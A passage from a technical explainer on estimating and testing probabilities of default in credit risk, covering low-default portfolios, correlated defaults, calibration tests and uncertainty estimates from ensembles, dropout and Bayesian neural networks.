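With three defaults, pooling gives even the best grade a PD far above the portfolio's average default rate of 0.375%. The gap between A and B comes only from the number of borrowers in each pool and does not measure how much safer A's borrowers are. If two defaults fell in B and none in C, C's bound could also drop below B's. Pluto and Tasche suggest adding imaginary defaults to C until the order is right again. To lower the PDs overall, they suggest scaling them so that their average equals the upper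 bound for the whole portfolio, which reduces the three-default figures to 0.74% for A, 0.84% for B and 1.22% for C. Scaling to the observed default rate instead would remove all the prudence from the estimates.

The bank must also choose a confidence level, and nothing in the data tells it which. With one default among 1,000 borrowers, the upper bound is 0.17% at a confidence level of 50% and 0.47% at 95%. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, looked for a way to avoid this choice. He showed that, for independent defaults, the upper bounds are also Bayesian credible bounds. With *k* defaults among *n* borrowers, both are quantiles of a Beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*, and the prior behind it leans slightly towards high PDs. A bank that accepts this prior can take the mean of the distribution as its PD:

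$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

A uniform prior, which treats every PD from 0 to 100% as equally likely, gives an estimate of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for *k* defaults among *n* borrowers. For one default among 1,000, both estimates are 0.20%, between the 50% and 75% confidence bounds. For no defaults among 500, both are also about 0.20%, a third of the 95% bound. Tasche mentions work with other priors by Kiefer, who drew them from expert judgement, and by Orth, who estimated them from data. Kiefer's approach replaces the subjective confidence level with a subjective prior.

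A lender deciding whether to make a loan should use these means rather than an upper bound, because pricing at the 95% bound would drive away borrowers who are profitable on average. Upper bounds are appropriate for calculations meant to be cautious, such as the margin of conservatism in bank capital.

### When defaults move together

The intervals so far rest on the assumption that borrowers default independently. But borrowers share an economy, so a year with few defaults may mean that they are safe or only that the year was good. Grigutis (2023), in *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, rederives Pluto and Tasche's method partly to clarify the difference between independence and conditional independence. Two borrowers' defaults may be independent once we know the state of the economy, but far from independent when we don't.

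The single-factor model, also known as the Vasicek model, puts this into a formula. Each borrower *i* has a financial position at the end of the year

$$Y_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,S + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\xi_i$$

where *S* is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and $\xi_i$ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution and are independent of each other, so $Y_i$ does too. The asset correlation *ρ* is the correlation between any two borrowers' positions. A borrower defaults if $Y_i$ falls below a threshold, and to make the PD come out right the threshold has to be $\Phi^{-1}(PD)$, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

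Now fix the economy at *S* = *s*. The borrower defaults if

$$\xi_i < \frac{\Phi^{-1}(PD) - \sqrt{\rho}\,s}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

and since $\xi_i$ is standard normal, the probability of this is

$$p(s) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(PD) - \sqrt{\rho}\,s}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

In a large portfolio, luck averages out and the default rate for the year is close to *p*(*s*). With a PD of 2% and an asset correlation of 15%, the rate is 1.3% in a median year (*s* = 0). It rises to 3.5% at *s* = −1 and 8.3% at *s* = −2. The economy falls below the first level about one year in six and below the second about one year in 44. These bad years pull up the average, so about two thirds of years have a default rate below the long-run PD. A bank whose short history includes no recession will probably underestimate the PD.

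The spread of yearly default rates can be calculated from the probability that two borrowers both default. If borrowers were independent, this probability would be 2% × 2% = 0.040%. In the model it is 0.088%, the probability that two normal variables with a correlation of 15% both fall below the threshold. The difference is the variance of *p*(*S*), and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 2.2 percentage points.

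If a bank has *T* years of data with *N* borrowers in each, and the years are independent, the variance of its long-run average default rate is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{PD(1-PD)-\sigma^2}{N}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of *p*(*S*). More borrowers shrink only the second term. For ten years of data and a PD of 2%, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Asset correlation | Standard deviation of yearly rate | Standard error, 1,000 borrowers a year | Standard error, 100,000 borrowers a year |
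|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 15% | 2.2 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 24% | 3.0 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

At a correlation of 15%, the error is five times what the formula for independent defaults gives, and 10,000 yearly observations carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. Having a hundred times as many borrowers would barely reduce the error. The bank would need 40 years of data to halve it.

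In *The Estimation Risk and the IRB Supervisory Formula*, Casellina, Landini and Uberti (2021) list three common mistakes in calculating the variance, which are dividing *PD*(1 − *PD*) by the number of borrowers, by the number of years, or by the product of the two. Their own formula keeps only σ²/*T*. Wosnitza, in *Variance estimation for the quantification of the margin of conservatism category C*, objects that this ignores the number of borrowers, although European supervisors expect the allowance for error to grow as observations become fewer. He derives an estimator that includes it, which had less bias and less variance than two alternatives in most of his simulations. For the portfolio above, the omitted term is only 4% of the variance with 1,000 borrowers a year, but it would be 44% with 50.

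Casellina and colleagues apply their formula to 13 years of default rates for Italian households. The rate averaged 1.44% and peaked at 2.14%. With an asset correlation of 15%, the value in the capital rules for mortgages, the standard error is 0.47 percentage points, and the true long-run default probability should be below 2.21% with 95% confidence.

That correlation may be too high for these households. At 15%, the model implies about a 21% chance each year of a default rate above 2.14%, so 13 independent years would all avoid such a rate only about 5% of the time. A lower correlation would fit better and narrow the error bar, but 13 years are too few to establish that it is lower, particularly as the years are not independent. Casellina and colleagues concede that data typically contradict the assumption of independence between years, and that dependence would increase the variance. As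 an illustration, Pluto and Tasche set the correlation between the economy in one year and the next at 0.3. With that value, the standard error for 1,000 borrowers over ten years rises from 0.70 to about 0.88 points.

Correlation has an even larger effect on estimates for portfolios with few defaults. In Pluto and Tasche's example with three defaults, an asset correlation of 12% raises the 95% bound from 0.97% to 3.42% for grade A and from 1.57% to 4.41% for grade C. Tasche's Bayesian mean for one default among 1,000 borrowers rises from 0.20% with independent defaults to 1.70% at a correlation of 18% and 2.72% at 24%. When defaults are correlated, the one observed year could have been very good, so a PD of several percent is hard to rule out. The choice of prior then matters too. Excluding PDs above 10% from the prior makes no visible difference to the estimate for independent defaults,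 but it lowers the 2.72% estimate to 2.29%.

Extra years of data reduce the uncertainty much more than extra borrowers do, because five lucky years in a row are much less likely than one. For grade C with no defaults and a correlation of 12%, Pluto and Tasche's 95% bound is 2.78% after one year and 0.37% after five.

A scorecard's covariance matrix has the same weakness, because it also assumes that borrowers default independently. Suppose a lender fits its model to a single year of loans, with a one-year PD of 6% and an asset correlation of only 5%. The default rate would vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, but a sample of 105,000 borrowers would produce an interval only about 0.3 points wide. The bootstrap doesn't fix this if it resamples borrowers, because every new sample comes from the same year. The lender would have to resample whole years, and it rarely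 has enough years of data.

### The wrong model

More data of the same kind will narrow the interval around an estimate even if the estimate is wrong. A standard scorecard adds up the log-odds for each characteristic, which means that their effects on the odds multiply. Suppose the true PD is 2% for borrowers with no warning signs, 6% for those with only one of two signs (a missed payment or nearly exhausted credit limits), and 10% for the few with both. The model estimates that each sign roughly triples the odds, so it predicts a PD of about 17% for borrowers with both. With a million records, the interval around 17% would be very narrow and would exclude the true 10%. The modeller can add a term for the combination, but only after noticing that it's needed.

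Choosing characteristics creates a similar problem. If a modeller tests 100 characteristics that have nothing to do with default and keeps those significant at the 5% level, about five will survive, each with a 95% interval that excludes the true value of zero. The intervals would be correct if the modeller had chosen the characteristics in advance, but selecting them from the same data makes the intervals too narrow. Repeating the selection in every bootstrap round reveals some of this extra uncertainty, because weak characteristics are selected in some rounds and not in others.

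Comparing models also shows how much the choice of model matters. Blattner and Nelson used data on 364,979 US mortgage applicants to train a logistic regression on 35 credit-report variables, and a random forest and a boosted-tree model on 219. Their models predicted default about as well as VantageScore 3.0, the commercial score they were studying, yet the correlation between that score and the boosted trees' PDs was only 0.76. They interpret this as showing that the two are similar, and part of the gap from a perfect correlation must come from comparing a score with a probability, which is on a different scale. But with a correlation of 0.76, two equally good models could still give one applicant quite different PDs, and neither model's covariance matrix would show that.

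A model that is right for past borrowers can still be wrong for new ones, a problem called distribution shift. The interval doesn't account for this, because it depends only on the old sample and the applicant's characteristics. With an asset correlation of 5%, a downturn of one standard deviation raises a PD from 6% to 8.6%, above the cut-off of 7.7%. A downturn is temporary, but other shifts can last. If the lender starts to advertise through a price-comparison website, it may permanently attract people who have been refused elsewhere but look the same on paper as its old customers. The lender will only be able to detect this from later default rates.

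### Refused applicants

Lenders observe outcomes only for the applicants they approved. If a lender refuses applicants based only on the characteristics in its scorecard, the borrowers it approves still represent others with the same characteristics, but the model has to extrapolate to profiles the lender never approves. The problem is worse when the lender also uses information that the scorecard lacks.

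Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical scorecard entries and an average PD of 10%. Underwriters read their bank statements and approve the 400 who look safest, whose average PD is 6%. About 24 of them default. A model refitted to these loans will give everyone with those entries a PD of 6%, with a Wilson interval of 4.1% to 8.8%. That interval excludes the true average of 10% for all applicants, and the 600 who were refused have an average PD of 12.7%. If the lender then replaced the underwriters with the new model, it would approve all 1,000.

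Estimating how refused applicants would have behaved is called reject inference. In one of their two methods, Blattner and Nelson followed refused mortgage applicants through their credit reports for 24 months and checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on file. A stricter definition of default misses some people who would have defaulted on a mortgage, while a looser one, such as a single missed card payment, includes many who wouldn't have. Blattner and Nelson chose the 90-day definition after comparing several on approved borrowers, for whom they could see both mortgages and other loans.

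Their other method uses the timing of regulatory examinations. Regulators periodically examine how well US banks lend to their local communities, and banks approve more mortgages just before an examination. They would have refused some of the extra borrowers a few months earlier or later, so these borrowers' default rate shows how risky marginal applicants are. The further that rate exceeds the average borrower's, the better the bank's screening distinguishes risky applicants from safe ones.

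A single lender can use the first approach if it buys credit reports on people it turned down. The result is still a proxy, because people in financial difficulty don't stop paying all their debts at once, and some lenders don't report missed payments to the credit bureaus.

### Thin files

Blattner and Nelson had outcomes for both approved and refused applicants, so they could measure how well the score worked for different groups. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. The share of the variation in default that the score explained was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for the poorest quarter. The estimates based on bank examinations were similar, with AUC gaps of 5% and 10%, respectively.

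Noise also flattens the relationship between score and default. When scores are very noisy, many of the very good scores are too high and many of the very bad ones are too low, so the default rates at both ends move towards the average. Blattner and Nelson found a flatter relationship for the disadvantaged groups. Their simulations show that noise alone can make the same score correspond to different PDs in different groups, even if no group is systematically scored too high or too low.

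With a few assumptions, their estimate that the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants gives error bars for individuals. Suppose true log-odds of default have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the score measures them with noise that has a standard deviation of 1.1 for minority applicants and 0.5 for others. These values are invented, and only the ratio of the two noise levels comes from the study. Given the score, the lender's uncertainty about an applicant's log-odds then has a standard deviation of 0.74 for minority applicants and 0.45 for others. Around a central PD of 6%, the 95% credible interval would be 1.5% to 21% for a minority applicant and 2.6% to 13% for another applicant. The covariance matrix of a large scorecard would give both applicants an interval a fraction of a percentage point wide, because it measures only how well the lender knows the coefficients.

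Better data would shrink some of this noise. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for both groups would reduce the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would be loans that lenders should have made anyway.

Some of the noise may be impossible to remove. Differences in credit files explain half of the gap in predictive power, and the other half is concentrated among people with no default on record. Blattner and Nelson suggest that creditors may report missed payments differently for different groups, or that default may be inherently harder to predict for people whose finances are more exposed to shocks. In the latter case, the remaining spread is outcome uncertainty, which a fuller credit file would not reduce. Blattner and Nelson also had to infer ethnicity from names and addresses,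 and to rely on a credit bureau's algorithm to estimate income. Misclassifying people makes the groups look more alike, so the true gaps may be larger than the measured ones.

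## How can a lender test its probabilities and their error bars?

The simplest test of PDs is a reliability analysis, which compares them with the default rates later observed in groups of borrowers. Suppose a lender made 10,000 loans a year ago. It sorts the borrowers by PD, divides them into five groups of 2,000, and calculates each group's mean PD and default rate. If defaults are independent, a Wilson interval around each default rate shows how much of its difference from the mean PD could be due to chance.

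| Group | Mean PD | Defaults | Default rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 34 | 1.7% | 1.2% to 2.4% |
| 2 | 2% | 50 | 2.5% | 1.9% to 3.3% |
| 3 | 4% | 90 | 4.5% | 3.7% to 5.5% |
| 4 | 7% | 146 | 7.3% | 6.2% to 8.5% |
| 5 | 16% | 280 | 14.0% | 12.5% to 15.6% |

A reliability diagram plots these results with the mean PD on the horizontal axis, the default rate on the vertical axis and the interval as a vertical bar through each point. If the PDs were accurate, every point would lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Here the first point is above the diagonal and the last is below it, and neither point's bar reaches the diagonal. The model's PDs are too spread out, which often happens when a model has fitted noise in its training data. The mean PD and the default rate are both 6% across the portfolio, so comparing only those two figures would not have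 revealed the problem.

Groups with equal numbers of borrowers work well when defaults are rare. If the lender cut the PD scale into ten equal ranges, most borrowers would fall in the lowest range and the upper ranges would be nearly empty. A group of 50 borrowers with three defaults has a default rate of 6%, but the interval around it runs from 2% to 16%, so its point on the diagram is a poor test of the predicted PDs.

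### Scoring the probabilities

Several scores condense the comparison into one number. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome, where $y_i$ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and the model above scores 0.0545. If all borrowers in a group share one PD, as they do in a rating grade, the score splits into three parts. With $p_k$ for the PD of group *k*, $d_k$ for its default rate, $n_k$ for its size and $\bar d$ for the overall default rate,

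$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-d_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(d_k-\bar d)^2 \;+\; \bar d(1-\bar d)$$

The first part measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how much the groups' default rates differ from the average, and the third depends only on how common default is. For the model above, the calculation is 0.0001 − 0.0020 + 0.0564. Resolution is about twenty times as large as miscalibration, so a model can improve its Brier score substantially without its PDs becoming any more accurate. *Calibration of Machine Learning Classifiers for Probability of Default Modelling* (2017) lists the score among the common measures of calibration, but the Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* rejects that use and treats the score as a measure of discrimination.

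Log loss is the average of −ln(*p*) for borrowers who defaulted and −ln(1 − *p*) for those who repaid. Confident mistakes raise it sharply, and a single default by a borrower with a PD of zero makes it infinite. Log loss and the Brier score can rank the same errors differently. The error in group 5 (a PD of 16% against a true rate of 14%) raises the Brier score eight times as much as the error in group 1 (1% against 1.7%). The error in group 1 raises log loss more, because the true rate there is 70% higher than the PD. A lender with mostly safe borrowers will probably care more about errors like the one in group 1.

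The expected calibration error is the average gap between PD and default rate, weighted by group size, and is 0.8 percentage points in the example. It depends on how the lender forms the groups, and chance inflates it when the groups are small. If 500 loans, each with a true PD of 6%, were split into ten equal groups, even perfect PDs would have an average error of about 2.6 points.

When defaults are rare, some of these scores look excellent even for a useless model. The first three rows of the table show a model that gives every borrower the overall default rate. Accuracy is the share of borrowers the model classifies correctly if it predicts default whenever the PD is above 50%.

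| Model | Default rate | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same PD for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0.2500 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Same PD for everyone | 6% | 94% | 0.0564 | 0.227 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Same PD for everyone | 1% | 99% | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Five groups above | 6% | 94% | 0.0545 | 0.211 | 0.008 | 0.71 |

As defaults become rarer, the useless model's accuracy, Brier score and log loss all improve, while its calibration error stays at zero. Only the AUC shows that the model is useless. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) left accuracy out of its evaluation of a credit model because predicting that nobody defaults would have been right for 78% of the applicants.

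The remedy is to compare each score with the one a constant PD would get. For the Brier score, Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, divides the score by $\bar d(1-\bar d)$, the constant PD's score, and subtracts the result from 1. The five-group model gets 3.3%, and correcting every group's PD would raise the result only to 3.5%. Such low values are normal, because most of the variation in defaults is outcome uncertainty that no model can remove. Without this comparison, a Brier score is hard to interpret. Nortey, Asante-Koranteng and colleagues (2026), in *An Optimised Greedy-Weighted Ensemble Framework for Financial Loan Default Prediction*, cite a score of 0.18 as evidence of reliable probabilities, but a constant PD would do better on any sample in which fewer than about 24% of borrowers defaulted.

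### Testing one grade at a time

A lender can use a binomial test to check the single PD it assigns to a rating grade. The lender calculates the probability of seeing at least the observed number of defaults if the PD were correct, and rejects the PD if that probability is below 5%. With a PD of 2% and 500 borrowers, it should expect 10 defaults. The probability of 15 or more defaults is 8.1% and the probability of 16 or more is 4.7%, so the lender rejects the PD if at least 16 borrowers default.

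This test often fails to detect a serious error. If the true PD is 3%, the lender should expect 15 defaults, and it will see the 16 or more needed to reject its estimate only about 43% of the time. The lender is therefore more likely than not to keep a PD that understates its expected losses by a third. If the true PD is 4%, the test will detect the error about 85% of the time. The grade would need about 1,400 borrowers for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true PD of 3%.

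The European Central Bank has the banks it supervises report a slightly different test, the Bayesian Jeffreys test, specified in its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019). With *D* defaults among *N* borrowers, the lender's belief about the true PD is a Beta distribution with parameters *D* + ½ and *N* − *D* + ½. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, that the true PD is below the stated one. In the example, 16 defaults give a p-value of about 3.5% and 15 give 6.2%, so this test also rejects at 16.

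The binomial and Jeffreys tests differ when defaults are very few (Tasche, 2020, *Proving prediction prudence*). If one borrower in a grade of 100 defaults and the stated PD is 0.1%, the binomial p-value is 9.5% and the Jeffreys p-value is about 2%, so only the Jeffreys test rejects the stated PD at the 5% level.

Passing either test does not show that a PD is high enough. Tasche compares a pass to an acquittal for lack of evidence. He suggests adding the opposite test, which assumes that the PD is too low and rejects that assumption only if there are unusually few defaults. With 500 borrowers and a PD of 2%, it would take four defaults or fewer to reject it. Five to 15 defaults would not settle whether the PD is too low. He also recommends repeating each test with borrowers weighted by loan size. He would accept a PD as prudent only if both versions agree, but would investigate if either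 suggests it is too low.

Banks test many grades at once, so some correct PDs will fail by chance. With twenty grades and a 5% test, the lender should expect one false alarm. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test avoids this by combining the grades:

$$H = \sum_k \frac{(n_k p_k - D_k)^2}{n_k p_k(1-p_k)}$$

where $D_k$ is the number of defaults in grade *k*. For the five groups at the start of this section, *H* is 20.0. It would exceed 11.1 only 5% of the time if all five PDs were right, so the test rejects them, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong. *Validation of credit default probabilities via multiple testing procedures* (2010) keeps a separate binomial test for each grade and corrects for the number of tests instead.

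In a very large grade, unlike a small one, a slight gap between the PD and the default rate can be enough to fail the test. Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, describe a grade of 9,493 companies with a PD of 1.54% and a default rate of 1.75%. It failed the binomial test, so about €29 billion of loans counted as miscalibrated. A PD only 0.036 percentage points higher would have passed. A pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the PD is far too low, so a lender should also report the size of the gap.

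### Good years and bad years

These tests all assume that borrowers default independently, so a correct long-run PD can fail them in a recession. Tasche considers a grade with 1,000 borrowers, a PD of 1% and 19 defaults. If defaults are independent, the chance of 19 or more is 0.7%. With an asset correlation of 5%, it is 11.1%, which is too high to justify rejecting the PD.

Good years cause a less visible error by hiding PDs that are too low. An example is the grade with 500 borrowers and a stated PD of 2%, assuming an asset correlation of 15% in the single-factor model.

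- In a year one standard deviation worse than the median, a PD of 2% that is correct in the long run fails the binomial test about 70% of the time.
- In a median year, a grade whose true long-run PD is 3% has a default rate of only about 2.1%. The test catches the error about 6% of the time, instead of 43%.
- In a year one standard deviation better than the median, the same grade should have three or four defaults. Tasche's opposite test would then "prove" nearly three times out of four that the 2% is prudent.

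A lender can raise the limit to allow for correlation between borrowers. Casellina and colleagues calculate that, with 200 borrowers and a PD of 5%, an asset correlation of 5% raises the highest default rate consistent with the PD from 7.5% to 10%. Bad years also tend to follow bad years. If this persistence is about 40% from one year to the next, as their data suggest, the limit rises further, to 10.5%.

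In a test of PDs for small and medium-sized companies at 45 European banks from 2017 to 2024, grades holding 16.7% of the loans by value failed the plain binomial test, but that share fell to about 3% after a correction for both kinds of correlation. The true share of faulty PDs could be higher than 3%, because the correction raises the limit and so more faulty PDs pass. The result also depends on the correlation the tester assumes. In the example, a correlation of 10% instead of 5% would raise the limit to 12%.

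The plain test is easier to defend if the PD already reflects the current economy, for instance because the model includes the unemployment rate. Tasche notes that defaults may then be close to independent, given the PD. For long-run PDs, he describes a test that doesn't need borrowers to be independent within a year. It averages the default rate over several years and estimates the variability of that average from the differences between years. In his simulations with five years of data and a stated PD of 2%, a test with a nominal error rate of 10% rejected the PD only 30% of the time when the true value was 2.5%. The Basel Committee concluded in 2005 that there were "no really powerful tests of adequate calibration" and that correlation between defaults might make such tests impossible to develop.

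### Testing the error bar

All of these tests check the PD itself. An error bar adds a range that probably contains the true PD, which nobody ever observes. A single borrower's outcome can't show whether the range is right. An interval of 2% to 14% contains neither 0 (repayment) nor 1 (default), so it will "miss" either way.

The lender can't use squared errors to check the width of an error bar either. A large group of borrowers like A would have the same Brier score, 0.0564, as a large group like B, although only B's PD is uncertain. The lender can test B's error bar only by learning more about people like B. If it collects their bank statements a few months later and rescores the borrowers, about two-thirds should move to around 2% and one-third to around 14%, and those groups should then default at those rates. If nearly all of them stay close to 6%, either the error bar was too wide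 or the bank statements contain little new information.

For grades, the lender can test coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the value they are meant to contain. To test against next year's default rates, it needs intervals for those rates, which are wider than intervals for the PD. In the previous section, a grade with 20 defaults among 1,000 borrowers had a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 3.1% for its PD. Next year's default rate among another 1,000 borrowers with the same PD would fall in that range only about 83% of the time, even if defaults were independent, because the new rate has its own random variation. An interval for next year's rate has to include both this variation and the uncertainty in the PD, and would run from about 0.8% to 3.2%. If defaults are correlated, it must be wider still to allow for a good or bad year.

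The lender then counts the misses. Out of 100 independent 95% intervals, it should expect five misses, and ten or more would be suspicious. If the intervals covered only 90% of outcomes, it would see ten or more misses about 55% of the time. Testing a hundred grades in the same year provides much weaker evidence, because one recession could make most of their intervals miss together. The lender also has to check how wide the intervals are, since an interval from 0 to 100% never misses.

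*Multivariate Residual Estimation Risk* (Manuge, 2026) calculates how large a buffer past estimates would have needed. If the default rate exceeded the PD by at most 0.8 percentage points in 95% of past cases, the 95% buffer is 0.8 points. A negative buffer means the PDs already contained enough margin. The method works for grades but not for individual outcomes. If every borrower had a PD of 6% and 6% of them defaulted, the 95% buffer for individual outcomes would be 94 points, because each default counts as a rate of 100%.

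Manuge's buffer is the same for every estimate, so it doesn't show whether the error bars are wider where the estimates are less accurate. To check that, a lender could sort customer segments by the width of their error bars and compare how far default rates fall from the PDs. For example, some segments of 1,000 borrowers with a PD of 6% might have a standard error of 0.5 points, and others 2 points. If defaults are independent, chance alone gives each segment's default rate a standard deviation of about 0.75 points, so the gap between PD and default rate should have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points in the first set of segments and 2.1 in the second. If it is 0.9 in both, the wider error bars contain no useful information, even though their coverage would look excellent.

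### Simulated borrowers and later years

Simulation lets a lender test intervals for PDs even though real borrowers' true PDs can't be observed. The tester chooses a rule that assigns each simulated borrower a true PD, draws defaults at random from those PDs, fits the model to the results and counts how many of its intervals contain the true values. Borgohain, Ackermann and Loaiza-Maya (2022), in *Bayesian Neural Network Versus Ex-Post Calibration For Prediction Uncertainty*, used a known rule to generate 10,000 cases from two characteristics, $x_1$ and $x_2$. They trained a neural network on 8,000 cases and tested its probabilities on the other 2,000 with log loss and a reliability diagram. The same data could be used to test intervals, because the rule implies an exact probability for every case, $\Phi(t(x_2)-x_1)$, where *t* is the curve they chose.

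The lender should measure coverage separately for different kinds of borrowers. Intervals that contain the true PD for 95% of borrowers overall may still miss it for nearly everyone with little credit history.

A simulation can only reveal problems that the tester builds into it. The previous section described a scorecard fitted to 105,000 borrowers from a single year, with a PD of 6% and an interval about 0.3 points wide. This interval contains the true PD 95% of the time if the simulated borrowers default independently, but it contains the long-run PD only about 4% of the time if they share an economy with an asset correlation of 5%.

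Later years are a harder test, because they include changes that nobody thought to simulate. The lender fits its model and sets its error bars using data up to, say, 2023, then compares them with defaults in 2024, without adjusting either after seeing the results. But one year is only one sample of economic conditions, and a quiet year is a fairly easy test. Results can also change quickly. In the data of Casellina and colleagues, the share of loans in grades that failed the plain binomial test was 26% in 2018, 10% in 2021 and 17% in 2023. They attribute much of the fall after 2020 to better data.

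### An interval for the AUC is not an interval for a PD

Recent credit papers report confidence intervals, but often for something other than a borrower's PD. Pratama and Tseng tested their model on 6,517 loan applications and obtained an AUC of 0.9539, with a 95% interval of 0.9462 to 0.9616. This interval shows how much the AUC might change with a different sample of test borrowers. Its width depends mainly on the number of defaulters in the sample, as the Basel Committee points out, and this sample had 1,422. A test set a tenth of the size would make the interval about three times as wide without changing any borrower's PD.

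PDs can also be badly wrong when the AUC interval is narrow, because the AUC depends only on the ranking. Pratama and Tseng's model had an expected calibration error of 0.117, more than twice their own limit of 0.05. They measured it on 500 cases in ten groups, where chance alone would produce an average error of at most about 0.06.

The bootstrap can produce both kinds of interval, so they are easy to confuse. Nortey and colleagues use it to examine how much their models' ranking performance varies between resampled datasets. An error bar for one applicant's PD requires refitting the model to resampled training data, as in the previous section. Resampling only the test borrowers leaves the model fixed, so the applicant's PD doesn't change.

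## How can a machine-learning model report its own uncertainty?

A neural network returns a single PD because training leaves it with a single set of weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's PDs fit the recorded defaults and repayments as well as possible. Many other sets of weights would have fitted those records almost as well but would give a new applicant a different PD. The network calculates its PD from the final weights alone, so the output doesn't show how much the PD would vary across those other sets. The network can therefore give a PD of 6% both to an applicant who resembles thousands of past borrowers and to one who resembles none of them.

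How close a PD is to 50% shows only how uncertain the outcome is, which is the same for every applicant with a PD of 6%. Borgohain and colleagues treat predictions near 50% as the most uncertain, but this doesn't help measure the model's uncertainty about the PD itself.

Training a second network to predict the size of the first network's errors doesn't necessarily help either. Ligeiro and Vilela Mendes (2013), in *Learning ambiguous functions by neural networks*, tried this on 1,000 credit applicants, 300 of whom were bad risks, and report that the second network missed only three serious errors. But these errors are gaps between the prediction and the outcome. If the first network gives the correct PD *p*, the average absolute gap is 2*p*(1 − *p*), or 0.113 for a PD of 6%. The second network therefore learns a function of the PD, and borrowers A and B would get the same value.

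### Fitting many models

To measure estimation uncertainty, a lender can fit several models that are consistent with its data and compare their PDs. In a deep ensemble, the lender trains the same neural network several times from different random starting weights. Suppose five networks give an applicant PDs of 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 12%. Their mean is 6% and their standard deviation is about 3.2 percentage points.

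The variance of the outcome splits as it did for borrower B. With *M* networks, PDs $p_m$ and mean $\bar p$,

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2$$

Here the variance of the outcome is 0.0564 = 0.0554 + 0.0010. Estimation uncertainty, the second term, is only 1.8% of the total, although the standard deviation of the PD estimates is half the PD itself. Machine-learning researchers often split the outcome's entropy instead of its variance, which puts the share from estimation uncertainty at 3.5%.

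Estimation uncertainty is a small share of the total because defaults are rare. If the standard deviation is *c* times the mean PD $\bar p$, the share is $c^2\bar p/(1-\bar p)$, which falls as the PD falls even if the relative error stays the same. If all five PDs were ten times smaller, the expected loss could be wrong by the same factor, but estimation uncertainty would be only 0.17% of the total. A lender that ignored estimation uncertainty whenever its share was below 5% would ignore nearly all of it in a low-risk portfolio.

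The lender's payoffs are a better guide. Under the 7.7% cut-off from earlier, the lender would lend at four of the five PDs and refuse at one. If the five are equally likely, knowing which is right would be worth €56 on a €10,000 loan.

The spread of an ensemble comes with no guarantee, however. In this example, most of it comes from one network, and without that network's 12% estimate the standard deviation would be 1.1 points. Training more networks would make the spread more stable, but it would still miss any error the networks share. For example, if the lender trains them only on approved loans, they will all tend to underestimate the risk of the applicants it refused.

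With boosted trees, the lender can vary the data instead of the starting point. It resamples its past borrowers, as in the bootstrap for a scorecard, and refits the trees each time, so that an applicant gets perhaps 200 PDs. Each sample contains about 63% of the borrowers, some of them more than once. If the lender uses a validation set to decide when to stop adding trees, it should separate that set from the training data before resampling. Otherwise, copies of the same borrower can end up in both sets, which will make the model overfit.

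Trees are also unreliable outside the range of the data. An applicant who earns ten times as much as any past borrower falls into the same branch as the highest earners on record. This happens in every resampled model, so the 200 PDs can be close together even when the lender has almost no evidence about the applicant.

### Dropout

Monte Carlo dropout produces many PDs from one network. Modellers often switch off a random share of the hidden units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one unit. They normally switch all the units back on for prediction. With Monte Carlo dropout, the lender keeps switching units off at random during prediction and scores the applicant, say, 100 times.

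The spread of these PDs depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the modeller chooses. Suppose ten hidden units contribute equally to a log-odds of −2.75, or a PD of 6%. Dropping 10% of them at random, and scaling up the rest to compensate, gives the log-odds a standard deviation of 0.29 and the PD a 95% range of roughly 3.5% to 10%. With the same weights and a dropout rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 0.87 and the range is roughly 1% to 26%. More data on past borrowers should narrow an error bar, but the number of borrowers doesn't enter this calculation. Extra data can change the weights, but that doesn't automatically narrow the range.

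### Bayesian neural networks

Ensembles and dropout don't explain why the lender should treat each of the models as equally plausible. A Bayesian neural network weights them by how well they fit the data and how plausible they were beforehand. The lender starts with a prior distribution over the weights *w*, which typically favours small ones, and combines it with the past loans *D*:

$$P(w\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid w)\,P(w)}{P(D)}$$

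The result is the posterior distribution. Every set of weights implies a PD for the applicant, so the posterior also gives a distribution of PDs. The mean of these PDs is the point estimate, and the middle 95% of them form a 95% credible interval.

*P*(*D*) is the hard part to calculate because it requires adding up the fit of every possible set of weights. Mbuvha and colleagues used a small network, with 23 inputs and five hidden units, but even that has 126 weights. They compared two ways around the problem.

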